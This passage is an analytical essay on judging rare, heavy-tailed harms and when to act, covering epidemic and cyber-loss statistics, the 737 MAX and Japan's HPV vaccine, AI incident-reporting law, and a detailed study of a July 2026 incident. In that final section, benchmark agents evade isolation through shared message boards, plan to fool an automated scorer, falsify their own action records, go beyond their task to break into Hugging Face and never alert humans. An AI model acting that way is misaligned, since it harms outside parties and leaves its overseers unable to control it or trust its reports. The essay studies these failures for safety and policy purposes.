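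The statistical objection is clearest for pandemics. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) applied their method to 72 epidemics from 429 BC to COVID-19. They estimated a shape parameter of 1.62 from the 25 or so epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths. The standard error was 0.52, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.6. A value below 1 would imply a finite mean, so even 2,500 years of epidemics don't settle whether the mean death toll is finite.

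Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same data and found that a lognormal distribution, which always has a finite mean, fits equally well. The logarithms of lognormal values follow a bell curve. A power law adequately described only the 21 largest epidemics, and its exponent kept rising as Corral raised the threshold, as it would with lognormal data.

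The lognormal alternative also implies a much higher average than the data show, with Corral's fitted values giving about 25 million deaths per epidemic instead of 4.9 million. More than half of that average comes from epidemics that would kill more people than the world contains. If we cap deaths at the world population, the average is still about 14 million, twice Cirillo and Taleb's estimate of 7 million for all the epidemics. Someone preparing for pandemics should therefore distrust the average in the data whichever distribution is right.

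### Which AI harms have heavy tails

The best evidence comes from cyber losses, most of which did not involve AI. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) reports that the mean loss in its database was about 160 times the median. About 5% of losses exceeded $10 million, 1.4% exceeded $100 million and 0.17% exceeded $1 billion. These shares imply an exponent of about 0.55 between the first two thresholds and 0.92 between the last two. A pure power law would have the same exponent throughout, so the tail may become thinner at the top, as in Corral's epidemics. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) reports Hill estimates of α below 1 across business sectors and warns that such losses may be uninsurable.

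Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, studied more than 150 cyber events that each hit several organisations, which a language model found in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They used the number of victims as a stand-in for economic loss. The fitted power law had an α of 0.74, so an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare. They estimate that an event 100 times the size of the largest in their data would happen once every 206 years and cost about $200 billion. The standard deviation of the 206-year estimate was 621 years. Their tests also could not exclude a lognormal distribution or a power law with an upper cutoff.

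They consider their forecast pessimistic because people react to a disaster in progress. During the NotPetya attack, for example, companies not yet infected switched off their computers. Faster attacks by AI agents might leave less time for such reactions, but this is conjecture.

Past incidents may also be poor evidence about the largest losses. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) distinguishes attackers who want money from attackers who want to destroy the financial system. The first group causes most incidents but has little reason to wreck the system it profits from. Suppose one loss in 1,000 comes from the second group and is larger than any loss the first group causes. The worst 0.1% of losses then all come from the second group, and data on a thousand more thefts would not help estimate their size. This conclusion follows from the model's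 assumptions, so its relevance depends on whether real attackers fall into two such distinct groups.

Nobody appears to have estimated the exponent that describes how quickly AI harms become rarer as they get larger. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses 1,498 incidents, but the data record severity as ratings rather than amounts. A rating of 4 is worse than a rating of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the ratings can't be used to estimate the exponent. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) notes that there have been too few AI catastrophes to estimate how strongly their losses are correlated, and recommends using cloud outages and similar events instead. Trout and colleagues write only that losses from AI agents "could become heavy-tailed" if little is done to control the worst risks.

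Without data, the best guide to how much harm varies is what limits the harm of a single event. A car can hit only the people near it, so the harm from one crash varies relatively little. A deleted folder may contain anything from old screenshots to a company's only customer database, so the harm from a deletion varies more. Computer worms and engineered diseases can spread from victim to victim, so the harm from attacks that use AI to create them would plausibly have tails like those of other cyberattacks and pandemics. This ranking of incidents by how much their harm varies is also conjecture.

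Even small failures could produce heavy-tailed harm if many copies of one model fail together. Suppose 1,000 companies use an agent that has a 0.1% chance of failing at each company on a given day. On average, one company is affected per day. If the failures are independent, the chance that more than five companies are affected on the same day is only 0.06%. If they all depend on the same fault, no companies are affected on an average of 999 days out of 1,000, and all 1,000 are affected on the other day.

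Real agents are somewhere between these extremes. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) notes that a single fault in a model can affect every firm using it at once, and Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80% of deployments. They add that most application developers keep a backup from another provider. But *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance, so a backup may share the fault. As of July 2026, Trout and colleagues knew of no major loss caused by an attack on a weakness common to all agents, but that is only weak evidence about how large such a loss could be.

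### Limits, scenarios and thresholds

Since the coding company can't estimate the tail of its loss distribution, it should try to limit the size of each loss. With a limit of $10,000, the average loss would be between $1,500 and $3,900 across the four exponents in the earlier table, instead of between $1,500 and infinity. With an exponent of 1.2, the limit would affect only 6% of deletions but prevent 53% of the harm, slightly more than halving the number of deletions would. Hourly backups would limit each loss to at most an hour's work, provided that the agent can't delete the backups.

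Limits in contracts, by contrast, don't reduce the harm. If the company's terms cap its liability at $10,000, a user who loses a $10 million database still loses $10 million. The cap protects the company and makes the risk easier to insure.

A limit on each loss also doesn't limit the number of losses. The software update imagined earlier, which brought linked folders to 1% of sessions, would cause about 3,000 deletions, which could cost up to $30 million even with the $10,000 limit. The company therefore also needs a limit on the total, such as a switch that blocks all deletions by the agent after the tenth suspicious one in an hour.

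Scenario analysis can help estimate the risk of a loss much larger than any seen so far. Engineers start with a disaster, such as the loss of a production database with no backup, and work out what would have to happen first. Suppose a survey of customers suggests that 1% of sessions with the trigger could reach such a database. With three deletions expected in the next 2 million sessions, the chance of losing at least one database is about 3%. The 1% may be wrong, but the company can check it with its customers, whereas three small losses contain almost no information about it.

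Trout and colleagues want insurers to develop such scenarios for AI, with estimates of the loss expected once in 100 or 250 years. They cite nuclear insurers, who had little data but estimated that a serious reactor accident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years, which proved roughly right. A government report at the time estimated once in 20,000. The insurers were predicting how often accidents happen rather than how much harm they do. Scenarios for severity have a less impressive record, since Henderson and colleagues note that published estimates for extreme cyberattacks ranged from 0.2% to 2% of GDP.

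The company should report the chance of exceeding a threshold rather than an average loss. This chance is always between 0% and 100%, even when the mean is infinite, and a customer can choose a threshold that matters to them, such as a loss that would bankrupt them. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) describes how to calculate it for many thresholds at once. Analysts simulate many years, drawing a random number of incidents for each year and a random loss for each incident, and count how often the losses exceed each threshold. The result is called a loss exceedance curve. The paper draws losses from a lognormal distribution and notes that this understates the extreme tail, so analysts should repeat the simulation with heavier tails and report the range.

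Analysts should also average the yearly chances across fits rather than the waiting times. Henderson and colleagues' figure of 206 years is the average waiting time across 10,000 fitted power laws. Suppose half the fits had given 20 years and the other half 392 years. The average waiting time would still be 206 years, but the average chance per year would be 2.6%, or about once in 38 years.

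## Deciding whether to act while the question is open

The invented company can't wait for better estimates before doing anything, because people are already using the new version. How much evidence it needs before acting depends on how much harm would come from responding to a flaw that doesn't exist, compared with ignoring one that does. A faint suspicion justifies a one-line warning to users, but not withdrawing a product that thousands of firms rely on.

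### The threshold for acting

Let *p* be the probability that the flaw is real, *C* the cost of acting needlessly and *L* the loss from failing to act on a real flaw. The expected cost of error is (1 − p) × C if the company acts and p × L if it waits. Acting is better when p × L is larger than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

p > C ÷ (C + L)

If missing a flaw and raising a false alarm are equally harmful, the company should act when a flaw is more likely than not. If missing a flaw is nine times as harmful, the company should act when the probability of a flaw is above 10%. The usual 5% threshold for p-values doesn't account for the harm from either error, so it can't determine whether a company should act.

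The engineers' 10% prior and the three deletions gave a 29% probability that the deletion rate had tripled. At that probability, acting is worthwhile if L is more than about 2.5 times C (0.71 ÷ 0.29). Allowing for uncertainty in the old rate lowers the probability to 22%, so L must be about 3.5 times C. If publicity had doubled the share of deletions that users report, the probability would be only 5%, and L would have to be 19 times C.

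L is the harm prevented minus the cost of acting, because the company pays that cost even when the flaw is real. If a rollback costs $10,000 and would prevent $40,000 of harm, then C is $10,000 and L is $30,000. The threshold is 25%, so 29% is just enough to justify the rollback.

### When the loss has no reliable average

The harm prevented is usually the hardest number to find. Suppose again that a rollback costs $10,000 over the next 2 million sessions. If the rate has tripled, the rollback will prevent two deletions on average. With a 29% chance that the rate has tripled, the rollback is worth its cost only if the average deletion costs more than about $17,000.

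The decision depends on how often a deletion causes a rare disaster, and the engineers can't estimate that from three known losses averaging $2,100. If one deletion in 1,000 destroys a $10 million database, the average loss is about $12,000 and the company should keep the new version. If one in 500 does, the average loss is about $22,000 and the company should roll back. The engineers would therefore learn more by asking customers what the agent can reach than by refining the 29% estimate.

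If the average loss is infinite, the threshold falls to zero, and any suspicion justifies any expense. The same reasoning would justify withdrawing the old version and every other agent that can delete files, so it gives no guidance. The company can avoid this problem by limiting the size of each loss before it considers a rollback. With the $10,000 limit discussed earlier, the average loss was between $1,500 and $3,900, far below $17,000, so the rollback would not be worth its cost under any of the four tail exponents.

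### Graded responses

Companies have options besides doing nothing or withdrawing the product. The invented figures below assume no limit on losses and an average loss of $25,000, so a tripled rate would cost users an extra $50,000 over the next 2 million sessions. The table counts only that extra harm.

| Response | Cost | Extra harm prevented if the rate has tripled | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
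| More logging | $500 | None directly | Depends on what the logs reveal |
| Users must confirm deletions outside the project | $2,000 | $40,000 | 5% |
| Rollback to the old version | $10,000 | $50,000 | 20% |
| Withdrawal of the agent | $400,000 | $50,000 | Never worthwhile |

At 29%, both the confirmation step and the rollback are better than doing nothing, but the company shouldn't do both. The confirmation step leaves only $10,000 of extra harm to prevent, so even if the flaw were certain, adding a rollback would only break even.

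A small precaution can also produce evidence. Each time a user refuses to confirm a deletion, the company gets a complete log of a near miss, and no files are lost. A partial rollback can be even more informative if the company gives the old version to a randomly chosen half of its users. Both groups then read the same news, have the same "report a problem" button and do the same kinds of work, which removes most of the distortions that made the original comparison doubtful. At the near-miss rates assumed earlier, a million sessions with each version would typically produce 15 near misses with the new version and five with the old. If the two versions were equally prone to near misses, a split at least this unfavourable to the new one would occur only about 2% of the time.

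AI developers sometimes take intermediate steps. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some internal work on its then-unreleased Astra model after deciding that the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. The pause was to last until stronger security controls were in place. Mengesha and colleagues propose grading responses by trend. They recommend urgent investigation and possibly regulation if exposure and the rate of harm are both rising, but continued monitoring if only exposure is rising. Their scheme needs data from two periods, so it is of little use in the first weeks after a release.

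### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed. A faulty sensor had sent false readings to MCAS, an automatic system that can push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. According to FlightGlobal, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a directive on 7 November reminding pilots how to respond to this kind of failure.

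In December the FAA estimated that if Boeing didn't redesign MCAS, there would be more than 15 fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over 30 years in a fleet expected to reach 4,800 aircraft, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared new software, which the FAA expected by July 2019.

This decision was less reckless than the estimate makes it look, because most of the predicted crashes were decades away. Spreading 15.4 crashes (the unrounded figure) evenly over 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years gives a 2.5% chance of another crash among the roughly 400 aircraft flying in the seven months until July. The true figure would be perhaps twice that, since the fleet would take years to grow to 4,800. A regulator who trusted the estimate could have seen the directive as a reasonable temporary measure, though even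 a 2.5% chance of losing everyone on board an airliner is very high by aviation's standards.

The estimate depended on the FAA's assumption that 99 of 100 crews would respond correctly within 10 seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). But in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took longer than that in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared this with the FAA. If one crew in four failed, rather than one in 100, the predicted number of crashes would rise 25-fold, and the chance of another crash before July would rise from 2.5% to about 46%.

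The FAA also had evidence from real flights. The same aircraft had reportedly suffered the same failure the day before the crash, and a pilot had saved it, so one of the two crews known to have faced the problem had lost the aircraft. The chance that at least one of two crews fails is 2% if one crew in 100 fails, and 44% if one crew in four fails. The likelihood ratio of 22 somewhat overstates the evidence, because a crash had prompted the FAA to study MCAS. The evidence was still a good reason to test the assumption, perhaps by putting ordinary airline crews in a simulator with the faulty sensor and no warning. That would have been far cheaper than grounding the fleet.

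After the Lion Air crash, the risk grew as Boeing delivered nearly 150 more 737 MAX aircraft, for a total of 387. In February 2019 the FAA's head of aviation safety described the crash to members of Congress as a "one-off". On 10 March an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff. As in the Lion Air crash, MCAS had pushed the nose down. The two crashes killed 346 people. Regulators grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash (Fortune, 2020).

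Steve Dickson, who later became head of the FAA, defended the original decision by saying the agency had not known the root cause of the first crash. He also said in written answers that the agency had known about the faulty sensor and the role of MCAS. Investigators took a year to reach a complete explanation, and few regulators could wait that long. The decision required only a probability that the aircraft would fail again and an honest estimate of how uncertain that probability was.

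According to The Columbian, the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) asked the FAA to show how its method's results vary with the inputs and to have outsiders check serious cases. The newspaper also quotes Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, on a different assessment. He had asked several pilots how often crews would respond wrongly to a failure, got hugely varying answers and settled on 1 in 100.

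The rule for acting was also too coarse. It required the FAA to issue at least a directive when a result exceeded 0.02 crashes. The 737 MAX's result was 770 times that limit, but the FAA had already issued a directive, so the rule required nothing more. The Transportation Department's inspector general later recommended that the FAA document how it decides whether to ground a fleet, according to HSToday.

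### Japan's HPV vaccine

Acting on a false alarm can also kill people. The HPV vaccine protects against the virus that causes most cervical cancer, and by 2013 it had reached 70–80% of eligible girls in Japan. *Resilience to HPV vaccine safety scares in seven countries* (Ellingson, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes how newspapers and television then publicised cases of girls with pain, uncontrollable movements and difficulty walking after vaccination. A government committee examined the cases in May 2013 and found no safety signal. The government suspended its official recommendation in June anyway, and coverage fell below 1% within a year.

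*A Reassessment of Serious Adverse Events After Human Papillomavirus Vaccination* reports that the committee's standard was whether it could deny an association between the vaccine and persistent pain. Almost no evidence can satisfy that standard, because a study can show that a risk is small but not that it is zero. The standard also leaves out the harm of acting needlessly. Hokkaido University's *HPV vaccine hesitancy in Japan could result in 5,000 additional death* (2020) reports a model in which the fall in vaccination leads to about 25,000 extra cases of cervical cancer and more than 5,000 deaths among women born from 1994 to 2007.

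The committee also lacked a baseline rate. *A Nationwide Epidemiological Survey of Adolescent Patients With Diverse Symptoms* later estimated that 20.2 in 100,000 unvaccinated girls had similar long-lasting symptoms over six months. At that rate, about 200 in a million vaccinated girls would have had them even if the vaccine was harmless. *No association between HPV vaccine and reported post-vaccination symptoms* (Suzuki and Hosono, 2018) analysed a survey of 29,846 young women in Nagoya and found no significant increase in any of 24 symptoms after vaccination. Other researchers reanalysed the same data and reported a possible association, but large studies elsewhere support the vaccine's safety.

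The suspension worked almost like a ban, even though the vaccine remained free and the government had only stopped recommending it. The step was reversible on paper, but the government did not restore the recommendation until April 2022. Each time the committee dismissed a link, public pressure prevented a change. By 2024, coverage had recovered only to 39%. The coding company should therefore decide in advance what evidence would end a temporary measure, and on what date it will lapse if nobody renews it.

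The suspension probably did not cause all of the damage, since some Japanese parents would have refused the vaccine whatever the government recommended. Denmark had a similar scare without suspending its programme, and its coverage still fell from about 95% to 47%. But Denmark's coverage then recovered to 89%, faster than Japan's, which suggests that the suspension made the damage in Japan much worse.

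### What the law requires

Lawmakers have set different triggers for reporting or fixing a problem. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers "serious incidents" involving high-risk AI systems, such as deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of fundamental rights. The provider must report an incident once it has established a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Even if it has established neither, it must report within a deadline that starts when it learns of the incident. Sidhu and colleagues give these deadlines as two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 otherwise. The Act's original timetable applied this duty from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems. Article 55 sets a separate duty for the most capable general-purpose models.

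California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models (the most advanced AI models) to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A California official said that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition.

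US vehicle law can require a recall before any accident has happened. A carmaker that finds a safety defect, meaning one that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, must tell NHTSA within five working days, notify owners and repair the cars for free. In a 1975 case about General Motors truck wheels, a federal appeals court held that a part is defective if it suffers a significant number of failures in normal use. What counts as significant depends partly on how important the part is to safety, so fewer failures are needed when the stakes are higher, as under the C ÷ (C + L) rule.

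| Law | Trigger | Must harm have occurred? | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident linked to a high-risk system | Yes | Report within 2 to 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | One of four kinds of critical safety incident | In three of the four | Report within 15 days or 24 hours |
| US vehicle-defect law | Defect that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents | No | Report within 5 working days and repair |

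The coding agent's three deletions probably wouldn't trigger either AI law. The losses were small, nobody was hurt, and a coding agent is not normally a high-risk system under the EU Act. By contrast, a carmaker would probably have to recall a car with a fault that could cause a crash and could be reproduced in 15% of tests.

### GovAI's proposals and the burden of reporting

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organisation GovAI, argues that these laws do not reliably bring serious incidents to light. The public learned of the recent ones from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that AI agents had attacked and voluntary disclosures by developers. OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but EU law does not require an independent investigation or require developers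 to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

Kara wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Developers would have to preserve specified data, make it easier to tell whose agent did something, and submit to independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases. They would have to plan repairs, which someone would check, and share what they learned. Pilot schemes would offer companies some legal protection for early, candid reports.

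Preserving data is the most relevant proposal when there are only a handful of incidents, because engineers can't replay a session if nobody saved its starting state. Including near misses would also help, for the reasons given earlier. Arnold and Llerena also say that the current laws require a company to know too much before it reports. Establishing whether a model was deceptive or whether an incident shows increased risk may take an investigation, but the report is meant to start that investigation.

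The best argument against wider reporting is that it could overwhelm regulators with trivial cases. The office that receives SB 53 reports told Mission Local that the law is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines a near miss as any event that could have caused harm but did not. The invented agent's sandbox blocked 150 deletions per million sessions, so under a definition that broad, a product with a billion sessions a year could generate 150,000 reports, mostly about harmless temporary files. Sidhu and colleagues note that people at AI companies already have to sort through large numbers of alerts, and that this burden will probably grow. Unverified reports can also do harm if they become public before anyone has compared them with a baseline, as Japan's experience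 shows.

This is a good argument against reporting every near miss separately, but a weak one against reporting the serious ones. If it costs $500 to examine a report, and a useful report prevents $1 million of harm, reports are worth examining even if only one in 2,000 is useful. A report of an agent escaping from its test environment easily meets that standard, while a report of a blocked attempt to delete a temporary file does not. Companies could report minor events as periodic totals and include the number of sessions, so that regulators can calculate rates. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic, aggregated and anonymised reports for similar reasons. They also suggest a brief initial notice when a full report would interfere with the incident response.

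The industry is less opposed to stronger rules than it was. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 after the summer's incidents did not trigger it.

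## The procedure applied to the Hugging Face attack of July 2026

The best known of that summer's incidents began on 7 July, when OpenAI started running a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent software with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but on 8 July some of them began leaving each other messages in a shared software repository. On 11 July hundreds of agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which locked out the last of them on 13 July.

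OpenAI let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that the agents worked out within hours how to produce the flags without using the weaknesses. But the agents had read the benchmark's paper and expected an automated scorer to inspect their records and reject flags obtained this way. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

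Early reports, including The Decoder's, said that the agents wanted to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues had a language model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 and an interest in solutions or other agents' attempts in 89, so most agents were labeled with both. The researchers did not check these labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, hiding the solutions better would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

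### Counting agents that influenced one another

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. There were about 700 cases if we count each agent that took part in an attack on an outside organisation, and one if we count the attack itself. The larger number describes the scale of the attack, but it greatly overstates the evidence that these models would do the same again.

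The agents read each other's messages and acted on them. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack until one agent confirmed a way to read Hugging Face's files. Participation then rose above 90%. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that traced back to that agent.

Survey statisticians have a formula for how much independent information a group of related observations contains:

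effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between any two members of the group, from 0 if they behave independently to 1 if they always behave alike. If ρ is 0.1, the 700 agents would provide as much information as ten independent ones, and if ρ is 0.5, as much as two. Adding more agents would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ. Nobody has measured ρ for these agents, but it was probably high.

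Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack quickly joined in, so almost any copy of these models would probably have joined under the same circumstances. At least one agent stayed out, writing that the activity was malicious. We can't infer from the 90% figure how often a group of agents would start such an attack, because the investigators observed only one group doing so.

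Behaviour that agents discover independently is better evidence of a repeatable tendency than behaviour they copy. The agent that founded the main message board did not know that others had started a different one about five hours earlier. At least three agents also seem to have falsified parts of their own records before another agent published a method that dozens then copied. The investigators reconstructed the times, so the order may be wrong. An analyst could count independent discoveries to judge how readily a behaviour arises, and copies to judge how quickly it spreads.

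Agents also occasionally restrained each other. One asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset from an email account it had gained access to. Another objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get access, and the first agent dropped the idea.

### Which rates can be calculated

The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had selected about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion, and later added an overlapping set of 1,196 that mentioned the main board. The collection covers nearly all the agents that used the board. The investigators checked 100 random messages from the board and traced 99 to agents in the collection.

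But it contains almost nothing about agents that stayed away, just as the list of damaged flights that NASA's managers discussed before the Challenger launch left out the undamaged ones.

| Rate | Available numbers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Board users that joined the attack | About 700 of 1,200 | Nearly 60% |
| Agents active on the board during the attack that joined | 533 agents | Over 90% |
| Transcripts with falsified records | At least 96 of about 1,300 | At least 7% |
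| Launched agents that joined the attack | About 700 of "tens of thousands" | Roughly 1–4% |
| Launched agents that cheated in any way | No count of cheating outside the board | Unknown |
| Attacks per session in ordinary use | None | Unknown |

The 1–4% estimate assumes that OpenAI launched between 20,000 and 90,000 agents. Even if the exact total were known, the percentage would describe only this experiment. If OpenAI had run the same agents one at a time, they could not have attacked Hugging Face as a group, and many might never have attacked it at all.

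The number of board users is also a poor estimate of how many agents cheated. The repository held about 18.8 million entries that did not look like messages, most of which seemed related to cheating on cybersecurity tasks. Some probably came from agents that never used the board, and the search that produced the transcripts would have missed them.

The transcripts allow only a rough comparison between models. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model", and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The search for board users found 1,074 transcripts from the internal model and 122 from Sol. These figures imply that about 60% of the internal model's board users joined the attack, compared with about 30% of Sol's. The internal model may have been more willing to attack, but its copies may also have been on the board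 at busier times or had larger budgets. We can't tell which model was more likely to find the board without knowing how many copies of each OpenAI launched.

None of the agents alerted a human. The investigators searched every transcript and found three to six in which an agent briefly considered it. If the 1,300 agents had acted independently, the rule of three would put the chance that an agent would alert a human below about 0.2%. But they didn't act independently, so the true limit is higher. Still, a developer should not count on one of its agents to report the others.

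### The benchmark and the models

ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its tasks are unintentionally impossible, meaning that the specified weakness can't be used to retrieve the flag. Wijk and colleagues conclude that impossible tasks drove agents to look widely for ways to cheat, and that this is how the agents found the repository and then each other. OpenAI had asked the researchers to examine whether the benchmark contributed to the misbehaviour. As the developer, OpenAI has an interest in that explanation, but the transcripts support it.

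But an impossible task was not enough to make an agent use the board. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and 35% had impossible tasks, that is 7,000 agents. At most 1,200 of them used the board, so at least 83% did not. As with the linked folders in the running example, the trigger must have had other parts, such as a shared repository, budgets that let some agents run for days, and other agents already looking for the same shortcuts.

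The share of impossible tasks among the attackers would show how much they mattered. Suppose 95% of the attackers had an impossible task, compared with 35% of all agents. An agent with an impossible task would then have been about 35 times as likely to join the attack as one with a solvable task:

(95% ÷ 35%) ÷ (5% ÷ 65%) = 35

If the share among attackers were also 35%, the impossible tasks would have made no difference to whether agents attacked. This calculation needs no transcripts from agents that did not attack, because the benchmark provides the comparison. Someone must still establish which tasks were actually impossible, since an agent's own opinion may be wrong.

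Even a ratio of 35 would not rule out a flaw in the models. An impossible task explains why an agent looks for another way to pass, but an agent could instead stop and report that the task can't be done. The instructions told the agents to use only the specified weakness. Many of them wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one justified continuing by writing "task impossible, peers doing it".

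The setting and the models' disposition therefore both help explain the attack. A systematic flaw needs a trigger, and this one can recur because developers will keep running large numbers of agents at once and some of the tasks they set will be broken. Repairing the benchmark would remove one part of the trigger, but the models would still be disposed to attack outsiders when they met another obstacle.

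Engineers could test how much each part of the trigger matters by replaying sessions with a solvable task in place of the impossible one, without the other agents' messages, or with an explicit ban on touching outside systems. The outside investigators could not do this for the model behind most of the attack because they had no access to it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers had none either. Engineers can still replay Sol's sessions, but Sol accounts for only about 5% of the attackers and may respond differently from that model.

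### Unreliable records and unreliable readers

The falsified records weaken the evidence further. In at least 96 transcripts (7%), an agent had falsified the record of some of its actions. The cases investigators found were all small, obvious tests. A more thorough forgery would be harder to notice, so 7% is a minimum. A replay that starts from a false record starts from the wrong state, so its failure rate may be weak evidence about the original session.

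The agents' written reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool the automated scorer rather than people. The investigators found no evidence that the agents had manipulated this reasoning, so it is more useful than the record of their actions. But it is still weak evidence of their motives, for the reasons shown by Anthropic's replays.

The investigators' first search for deception missed all the falsified records. They discovered the falsification only on their third visit, then ran a new search for it. Their earlier drafts had relied on 285 transcripts chosen for signs of intrusion, which turned out to contain only about 30% of the relevant activity. A company with three deletion logs should expect its understanding to change similarly when it obtains more data.

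Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They found that it made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. Rerunning the main searches with another developer's model would be a useful check, though both models can miss the same things.

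### The message boards came back

The strongest evidence for a repeatable flaw is that a repair failed. On 26 June, before the attack, an agent had gained administrator access to the repository, which agents were already using to exchange messages. Their heavy use caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI paused several evaluations while it investigated. On 6 July, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the repository, which erased the old messages, and approved the restart the next day.

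Agents were leaving messages again within about 20 hours of the first new runs. OpenAI had worked on the vulnerability that gave agents administrator access, but agents could still post messages with the ordinary permissions they needed to install software. Erasing the board and seeing messages return is similar to a rechallenge in medicine, and is much better evidence that the behaviour is repeatable than the number of agents on any one board.

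According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI also said in a presentation at the Black Hat security conference that agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May. These recurrences may have a common origin in training, which may have taught the models to look for such boards or rewarded cooperation more generally. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. Under either explanation, the models would still have a systematic flaw, but developers would need to change the training as well as the repository.

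The evidence is weaker for attacks on outside organisations. The Decoder reports that the agents also compromised credentials on four other platforms, but this was part of the same episode. In its presentation, OpenAI described a compromise of its own infrastructure that continued after 13 July, which suggests that the agents kept looking for access after they were shut out of Hugging Face.

The outage was a useful precursor, and OpenAI could have responded to it more cautiously with little effort. Giving each agent a separate repository before the restart would have closed the main channel, but not every channel, since some agents exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI also needed better monitoring. It took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to discover that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the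 FBI.

### What the investigation left out

The seven questions that OpenAI and the investigators agreed on did not cover whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. METR had already published a proposal for answering such questions, and The Decoder summarises that proposal. The table compares the proposal with the investigators' access.

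| Open question | Access METR proposes | Access in this investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a broader pattern? | Complete transcripts, and classifiers run on training data | Transcripts chosen for involvement in the incident |
| Would the agents do worse? | The ability to run every model involved in similar situations | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| How did training produce the behaviour? | Classifiers run on training data, and retraining with parts of the data removed | None, as the question was out of scope |

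The classifiers would be language models instructed to look for similar incidents during training. They could show how often agents had already broken out of a test or used a message board, and whether training had rewarded them for it. METR also wants investigators to interview staff, and those on the Hugging Face case interviewed nine researchers in some depth. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests first publishing basic facts from a narrower one. The Hugging Face investigation was a narrower one, with six days on OpenAI's premises.

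OpenAI and the investigators published separate reports on 26 August. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report in advance and did not check its claims. Their investigation also excluded the message boards in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. The best evidence for a broader pattern at OpenAI therefore comes only from OpenAI. That evidence is fairly credible, because a company has little reason to invent incidents that make its models look worse, but it may be incomplete.

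OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls in drafting. The report's counts probably deserve more weight than its praise for OpenAI's cooperation.

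### Anthropic's incidents

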